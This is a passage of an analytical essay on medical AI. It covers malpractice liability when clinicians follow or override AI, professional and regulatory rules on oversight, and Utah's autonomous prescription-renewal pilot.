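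Part of the penalty for overriding a correct flag may be fair. The flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, and missing a bleed after a warning is arguably more careless than missing one without a warning. But jurors know the flag was correct, which the radiologist did not know at the time. They may assume that AI flags are nearly always correct and that only a stubborn doctor would dismiss one.

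That can be badly wrong when the disease is rare. Berz gives the example of a mammogram test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, used where 1% of women have cancer. Among 10,000 women, it flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and 891 of the 9,900 without it, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. A radiologist who dismissed one of these flags at random would be right about ten times out of eleven, but lawsuits arise from the remaining cases, in which the woman has cancer.

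Information about error rates changed jurors' minds. Participants were more sympathetic to radiologists who disagreed with the AI if they knew that it made mistakes. The information also helped radiologists who had agreed with the AI. In one version of the bleed case, the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. About a third of participants who were told the AI's false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are wrong) sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told. Relying on an all-clear seems more reasonable if all-clears are hardly ever wrong.

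Blame also depends on how the radiologist uses the software. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's team gave 282 people the bleed case again. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag. She reported no bleed in both versions. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading, a difference of about 22 percentage points (plausible range roughly 11 to 33). Reading the scan twice brought the radiologist's risk of being blamed back to about what it had been without AI.

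The experiment can't show why, because the radiologist in the second version both read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. Jurors may have valued the extra effort, the independence or both. A version in which she read the scan twice after seeing the flag would help separate these explanations. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices must weigh the extra time double reading takes against the reduction in liability. If radiologists reread only the flagged scans, the extra time would depend mainly on how often the software raises false alarms.

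### When the AI recommends a treatment

Whether a treatment decision was right is often more open to opinion than whether a scan shows a bleed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated a 2021 American experiment about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consults the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a non-standard one, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient comes to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for the experts on whom German courts rely.

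| What the physician did | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave a non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among the Americans, the physician's rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points higher when she gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had advised. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable, whereas Price, Gerke and Cohen had suggested in 2019 that the law would discourage doctors from following such advice because it favours standard care. A physician therefore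 seems fairly free to use her own judgement when the AI recommends non-standard care, but takes a legal risk if she rejects its advice to give standard care.

All the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, even for the physician who went against both the AI and standard practice. The radiologist who overrode a correct flag was judged much more harshly, with nearly three-quarters of participants siding against her. Perhaps people are more forgiving about treatment because they accept that good doctors can disagree about it. The treatment question was also easier to agree with, since participants only had to judge whether other careful practitioners could have done the same. If the difference is real, clinicians face more legal pressure to defer in diagnosis, where the case for deferring is also stronger.

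Participants in all these experiments read a short summary on their own, while real jurors hear experts under cross-examination and then deliberate together. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the Americans they recruited, for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, as Penn State notes, but jurors' attitudes still matter because lawyers negotiate with a possible jury verdict in mind. The results are better evidence of which way AI sways jurors than of how many real cases a radiologist would lose.

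### Deferring for self-protection

These results support the earlier worry that a radiologist may protect herself by going along with a flag she doesn't believe. If the software finds nothing, agreeing with it may also help her defence a little. Or she could avoid taking a position by recommending another scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he fears an increase in defensive medicine, which is care that a doctor provides to avoid a lawsuit and not because the patient needs it.

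The rule used earlier for overrides also shows how a doctor's interests can differ from her patient's. A follow-up scan is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is greater than F/(F + M), where F is the harm from an unnecessary scan and M the harm from a missed bleed. If M is 49 times F, the patient should have the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. Now suppose a missed bleed would be just as bad for the radiologist, but an unnecessary scan would harm her only a tenth as much as it harms the patient. Her own threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 49), or about 0.2%. If she thinks only of herself, she will order scans for patients whose chance of a bleed is between 0.2% and 2%, and on average they will be worse off for having them.

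In the stroke case, a false alarm can lead the treating physician to withhold a drug that the patient needs, and a patient left disabled by an untreated clot might also sue. Bernstein's experiments all involved a real bleed or a real cancer, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who deferred to a false alarm.

Fear of being sued can also improve care by accident. In the study of middle ear images, clinicians were right only 32% of the time when they rejected the AI's answer, so pressure to agree with it would have helped most of those patients. But the pressure doesn't depend on how good the software is, because jurors who know nothing about its error rates may penalise a doctor as heavily for overriding a poor system as for overriding an excellent one.

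Hospitals could reduce this problem by measuring how often their software raises false alarms and making the figures available in court. A radiologist with a good reason to override the software would then have a better defence. If the figures showed that the software was rarely wrong, jurors might, perhaps rightly, judge her more harshly for overriding it.

### Blame without control

Many critics of keeping a human in the loop think the arrangement protects the technology at the clinician's expense. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gives this name to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. They protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

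One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from the readings they had that too much water was flowing. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed, but points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and that the automated system had information about the water that the operators could not see.

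Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* quotes Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers as saying that AI may place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, they cite research in which people held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health care organisations or regulators. They want organisations to give doctors checklists for evaluating AI advice, track what happens to patients, and let doctors practise with the systems in simulations.

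The finding that people blame physicians most doesn't by itself show that the blame is misplaced. The radiologist in Bernstein's case had the images and could have spent longer on them, so she had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish's idea applies better to a clinician who has 96 seconds to approve each of 300 recommendations and can't see what they are based on.

In May 2026 Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *The BMJ* that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The arrangement assumes that clinicians who already have little time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. They add that regulation of the software is patchy. In radiology, diagnostic AI counts as a medical device, but hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments without any regulator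 checking them, which may leave the clinician as the only safeguard.

In a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight "symbolic reassurance" and argue that a single reviewer can't detect some kinds of harm. For example, if software missed 8% of bleeds in one ethnic group and 4% in everyone else, somebody would have to compare thousands of results to see the difference. They also warn that in poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, relying on constant human review may increase the risk.

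These critics don't all draw the same conclusion. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, one of those who made the 2019 prediction about unusual AI advice, wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians to oversee AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen would instead make clinicians' oversight more effective. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises their article in *npj Digital Medicine*, which gives four conditions for it:

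- The clinician knows enough about the system.
- She has time to assess its output.
- She has the authority to challenge its recommendation.
- She is able in practice to intervene.

The operators at Three Mile Island could intervene, and did, but they didn't know enough to do it well. A clinician who approves hundreds of recommendations a day doesn't have time to check each one. A clinician whose hospital forbids her to depart from the software has no authority to overrule it, and one who sees the output only after the patient has received the drug can no longer intervene. It would be unfair to blame any of them for failing to stop a mistake as if they had the knowledge, time, authority and ability to prevent it.

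Meeting the conditions makes it fairer to hold a clinician responsible, but it doesn't ensure that her review helps the patient. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study could examine each image and disagree with the AI, yet on average its predictions didn't make them more accurate. A hospital could therefore meet all the conditions and still get better results by leaving some decisions to the software.

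### Who should pay

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. According to Bruce, its October framework had already criticised indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. Such a clause could leave a hospital paying for a vendor's mistake.

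A shield from liability would make clinicians less likely to defer or order tests out of fear, but an injured patient would get nothing unless somebody else had to pay. A broad shield would also weaken clinicians' incentive to notice a system's mistakes. A radiologist who doubted a system's flag because she knew the patient had surgery last week could let it stand, knowing that she was protected. If the shield covered any decision made with AI, doctors might even use AI mainly for the protection. A narrower law could protect a clinician who used an approved system as intended, considered what she knew about the patient and recorded her reasons. According to Berz, English law already provides much of this protection, because following an endorsed system is ordinarily reasonable.

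Making developers liable would place the cost on the companies that know most about their systems and can improve them. But a mistake doesn't prove that a system is defective. In the invented figures used earlier, software missed 3 bleeds per 1,000 scans and radiologists missed 8. If developers had to pay for all three misses, they would be liable even though their software missed five fewer bleeds than radiologists did. If they had to pay only for defects, patients would have to prove a defect in software that they can't examine. Berz notes that control is often spread among developers, the companies that adapt their models, hospitals and clinicians, which makes a defect even harder to prove. Developers might also protect themselves by setting their software to flag almost everything. This would be a form of defensive medicine, and clinicians would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

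Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability to move to the institutions that design and deploy AI. Hospitals choose the software and decide how much time clinicians have to check it, so they control most of the four conditions for oversight. Hospitals often pay for their employees' negligence already, but the patient first has to show that an employee was negligent. If the hospital were liable for the system as a whole, a patient could win without blaming the last person who handled the case. The objection is that hospitals may know little more than their doctors about how the software works, and small ones can't easily test it. Some might refuse to buy useful systems, and others might order clinicians never to override the software, which would protect the hospital in most cases but harm patients with unusual conditions.

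No-fault compensation would pay injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. Berz suggests that it might suit limited areas of medicine where opaque systems make it impracticable to establish who was responsible. Patients could receive money sooner, and clinicians would have less to fear. But patients would still have to show that the care, not the illness, had caused the harm. That can be difficult after a stroke, which damages the brain even with perfect treatment. The scheme might also cost more because more patients would qualify. Hospitals and developers would have less reason to prevent mistakes if they all paid the same into the fund. Patients might also be paid without learning what went wrong, unless the scheme investigated each case and published its findings.

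Courts could also divide the compensation according to how much control each party had. For a loss of $1 million, a hospital that gave its radiologists too little time might pay $600,000, a developer that hid a known weakness $300,000, and a radiologist who ignored an obvious sign $100,000. This seems fairer than making one party pay everything, but somebody has to work out the shares, and the patient may lose part of the money if one party can't pay. Berz thinks this change would probably need legislation.

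Deciding who is liable is simpler with autonomous AI because no clinician has reviewed the case. Legal protection for clinicians would matter little, and the remaining options would be to hold the hospital or the developer liable, or to pay patients from a compensation fund. Assistive AI will continue to cause harder disputes, because whether a clinician shares responsibility for missing a mistake should depend on whether they had the time and information to catch it.

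## What professional codes and regulators require

Courts judge clinicians after a patient is harmed, while medical associations, licensing boards and regulators try to settle in advance who may make a decision and who is responsible for it. Most of these bodies want clinicians to keep using their own judgement. But since January 2026, Utah has let a company's software handle prescription renewals, under an agreement that could eventually leave most renewals without a doctor's review.

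### What the American associations ask

The American Medical Association published its framework on the physician's role in August 2026, in the same week as the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI. The association lists five responsibilities that it expects physicians to keep however technology changes:

- preserving patients' trust through human connection
- exercising and promoting clinical judgement
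- leading changes in how medicine is practised
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training future physicians

The AMA expects clinical work to move between physicians, other professionals, patients and technology, and wants physicians to help decide who or what does each task. A radiologist could therefore stop reading low-risk mammograms without giving up any of the five responsibilities. But the AMA holds that physicians remain responsible for judgement, that is, for weighing evidence, risks and the patient's own goals, because patients will rely on them for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability" that technology can't provide alone.

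The appeal to accountability is Parsons and Rodman's argument, and better software would not weaken it. But synthesis and discernment are abilities, so whether software lacks them is a factual question, and the framework offers no evidence on it. The AMA also doesn't consider what a physician should do if a system makes better decisions alone than with her review. It wants patients' needs to guide medicine, which might require her to leave the decision to the system, but it also wants her to keep exercising judgement.

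John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight. Experiments and trials so far support this claim about outcomes for some tasks but not others. Whyte also told Owens that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. If so, it is less clear why a physician has to oversee the test.

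The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose members work mainly in internal medicine, has revised its position more visibly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) made ten recommendations on the college's behalf. The first was that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision making. Most of the others concerned privacy, testing, fairness and regulation. The college thought it too early to comment on the full implications of generative AI.

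The college's September 2026 paper is about what a physician owes an individual patient. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the paper asks physicians to lean towards telling patients when they use AI, and to treat its output as one input to their own judgement. It counts deskilling as an ethical problem because patients are harmed if a system errs and their doctor has lost the skill to notice. The ten recommendations of 2024 did not mention autonomous AI. The new paper allows it, but only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and always with a way to bring in a clinician.

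Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) gives some of the college's reasons. AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic relationship with them. These reasons apply more to choosing a treatment than to reading a scan.

Whether restricting autonomous AI to low-risk decisions protects patients depends on how much is known about the software's performance. If a hospital knew that software missed fewer brain bleeds than its radiologists, leaving the decision with them could be catastrophic for some patients. The same difference in accuracy at recognising mild rashes would matter far less. But wrongly believing that software is better also does the most harm in high-risk decisions. The college's limit therefore makes sense while there is little evidence, but less sense for a task on which large trials have shown the software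 to be more accurate.

### Reasons for following and reasons for overriding

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, issued *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, guidance that makes doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendation. A doctor who follows the recommendation should be able to give a rationale, and doing so without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why and be ready to defend the decision if the outcome is poor.

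The federation holds clinicians answerable both for following an AI and for overriding it, which is more even-handed than the mock jurors, who mainly penalised overriding. But it leaves open what counts as a rationale. A radiologist might write, "The software is right more often than I am on scans like this one, and I know nothing about this patient that it lacked." A board might reject that answer, because the federation regards failing to apply human judgement to an AI's output as a breach of professional duty. The board should accept it, because the radiologist has judged whether the software suits this patient and whether she knows of a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the software lacked.

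The International Code of Medical Ethics, last revised in 2022 by the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' associations, has a similar gap. It requires doctors always to exercise independent professional judgement, and to consult or refer to someone qualified when a patient's care is beyond their capacity. The association had human colleagues in mind, and a radiologist who is worse than software at finding bleeds could cite the first duty to justify overriding the software and the second to justify deferring to it. The duties are easier to reconcile if "independent" means free from improper pressure rather than unaided. In that sense, a doctor who relies on a laboratory's potassium result is still exercising independent judgement.

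The rule for nurses sounds stricter. In its 2022 statement on AI, the American Nurses Association treats AI as an adjunct to nurses' knowledge and skill, and holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails. This is fair if it means they must explain what they saw and did, but it would be unfair to blame them for a dose calculation error that they had neither the information nor the authority to question.

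### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI to build systems that people can effectively oversee. High-risk AI includes most AI medical devices that need outside assessment. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

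In its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, the World Health Organization makes protecting human autonomy its first principle, by which it means that people should stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. It suggests letting clinicians choose whether to use AI for a particular decision, having systems rank several options instead of giving one, and making sure clinicians can override the result.

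These rules protect the power to override an AI but don't explain when to use it. Pozzi and colleagues made the same complaint about Dr Parker's position. The clinicians in the middle ear study were using the power that Article 14 protects when they rejected the AI's answer, and they were usually wrong. Article 14 also requires that overseers be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't mention algorithm aversion, which can do as much harm.

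Legislators can't list every fact that would justify an override, because the useful ones are often those nobody foresaw. But they could require hospitals to apply Meehl's test to overrides, without dictating the answer in any one case.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah can temporarily waive its rules for companies that want to try out AI. In October 2025 it agreed to do so for Doctronic, a health technology company, and the service opened in January 2026. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

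1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks a prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor.

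The software may not start a treatment, change one or renew controlled drugs. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from software and can refer it to a doctor. The system starts as assistive AI and becomes autonomous in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

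The state also promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software handled, provided she had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. The promise protects her from blame for a decision she didn't make, but it means that a prescription can carry a doctor's name when no doctor has thought about the patient. Parsons and Rodman reject this kind of nominal responsibility.

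Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the roughly 190 drugs low-risk. But the list includes apixaban, an anticoagulant like those Dr Parker hesitated over. Renewing it could be dangerous for someone who has started to bleed. Letting the supply run out could also be dangerous, because the drug prevents clots, so a slow renewal by a careful doctor isn't automatically safer.

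Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results, which come from Doctronic's own reviewing physicians. The results per 100 requests are roughly as follows.

| Software's decision | First doctor agreed | First doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, wanting more information |
| Don't renew without a doctor (28) | 19 | 9, finding it too cautious |

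The doctor and the software therefore agreed in about 85 of 100 cases. Doctronic also reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or a second physician thought the renewal appropriate. That figure is biased in the software's favor, because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. As Jongsma and Sand would point out, the doctor and the software may also have both been wrong in some of the cases where they agreed.

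Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait for a doctor, but it might let through some requests that doctors were right to stop. The state has started an independent review, which could help show how many such requests there are.

The trial is also small for detecting rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250 patients and no serious harm, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

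Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with doctors as something to measure but sets no pass mark. For a second company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% in the first 250 requests and above 99% in the next 1,000. Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. These limits would exclude a bad system, but they would also exclude one that was clearly better than its reviewers, because it would have to disagree with them whenever they were wrong. The state would need to find out what happened to the patients to tell the two apart.

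In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial. The state declined. Officials reasoned in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the trial was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a fair answer for the first phase, which was still running in August, but the board was worried about what would happen when the reviews stopped. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the original agreement required doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients. If the state has accepted that change, it has given up much of the evidence it planned to collect before relying on samples.

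Mello warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved software from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. Choosing a first treatment needs more judgement than continuing one a doctor has already chosen, so good results from renewals would be weak evidence for letting AI write first prescriptions.

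Utah is now drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the 24 November draft, which separates three kinds of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before a provider reviews the action, but under an approved written protocol, much like the voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The draft lists five things that don't count as meaningful review, so a hospital would find it harder to call a system assistive just because somebody routinely clicks "approve". The company behind a system would be accountable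 in the same way as a provider, and patients could still bring malpractice claims.

### Examining software like a doctor

Doctronic treats its software as part of the practice of medicine, which American states regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some experts think Doctronic's software is one. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

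In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess generative AI devices. The agency would judge a device's risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, describes some of the agency's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection would rank as lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

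Testing would resemble a doctor's training. The first stage would be the equivalent of an exam, covering clinical knowledge, gathering information, recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and handing over to a clinician when necessary. Sending everybody to the emergency department would count as a failure. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device in a clinic with its output hidden from staff, or in a trial with patients.

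The FDA hasn't decided how good a device must be. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes its suggestion that devices be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice of standard matters for deferral. Suppose five doctors are right in 70%, 80%, 88%, 90% and 92% of cases (invented figures). The median is 88% and the average is 84%. If all five deferred to a device that matched the median, average accuracy would rise by four points, but patients of the two best doctors would get less accurate diagnoses. Matching the median would therefore justify requiring the whole department to defer only if the department couldn't tell its best doctors from the rest.

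Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the agency might test either the clinician and device together or the device alone, depending on how hospitals will use it. Testing them together would be more useful because it would show whether the clinician's review helps. The FDA already partly assumes that it does, since its risk scale ranks unsupervised action as riskier than supervised action. The *JAMA* essay disputes that unsupervised action is riskier when the system outperforms doctors.

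None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only, and the agency took comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would bring useful systems to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Somebody would also have to be ready to withdraw a device that performed poorly.

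### Are the codes self-serving?

Doctors write the medical codes, and they stand to lose work, income and status if software takes over their decisions. Some of the AMA's documents give reason to suspect that this self-interest influenced them. The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* is the agenda of a meeting held to prepare the AMA's framework. The meeting's aims included identifying physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" and clarifying how clinical judgement would "remain central". The organisers had therefore assumed, before the discussion began, that some responsibilities couldn't be delegated. In *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, published with the framework, the AMA asks governments and insurers to support "physician-led care" through regulation and payment. The association also wants a liability shield,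 which would make physicians less liable for their mistakes while they kept their authority.

Other ACP demands fit the charge of self-interest less well. The ACP wants doctors to tell patients about AI, although both patients and colleagues tend to think less of doctors who use it. It wants doctors to keep practising skills even where software could save them the effort. It also wants the time that AI saves to go into longer visits rather than more patients, which many doctors would enjoy but could reduce some doctors' income.

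The usual defence of self-regulation is that outsiders can't judge medical work well enough to protect patients. Utah's board made a version of this argument. According to Hooper Lundy, the board considers itself best placed to assess whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The board also had some reason to object to how the state proceeded. Its chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the trial from the news. The state had consulted other medical professionals, but none of the five AI specialists who oversee the trial is a doctor. State officials said Utah has no interest in any company's profits, but the early results are still not independent, because they came from Doctronic, which has a larger financial stake in them than any board member.

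The board's expertise is a good reason to give it the data and a say in the safeguards, because its members may know which drug interactions a questionnaire would miss. It is a weaker reason for a veto, because members can know how doctors usually renew prescriptions without knowing whether patients do better when software renews them. Utah has since set up a joint working group with the board, which seems a sensible compromise if the group sees the results before each stage of review ends.

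The World Medical Association's code forbids doctors to let possible benefit to themselves or their institutions influence their professional judgement. A medical association could apply the same standard to itself by stating what evidence would persuade it that its members should give up a task. For example, it might agree that radiologists should stop reading a class of scans if a large trial found that patients did at least as well when software alone read the scans. The AMA's framework names no such result. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the association is waiting for better evidence or would keep physicians in charge whatever the evidence showed.
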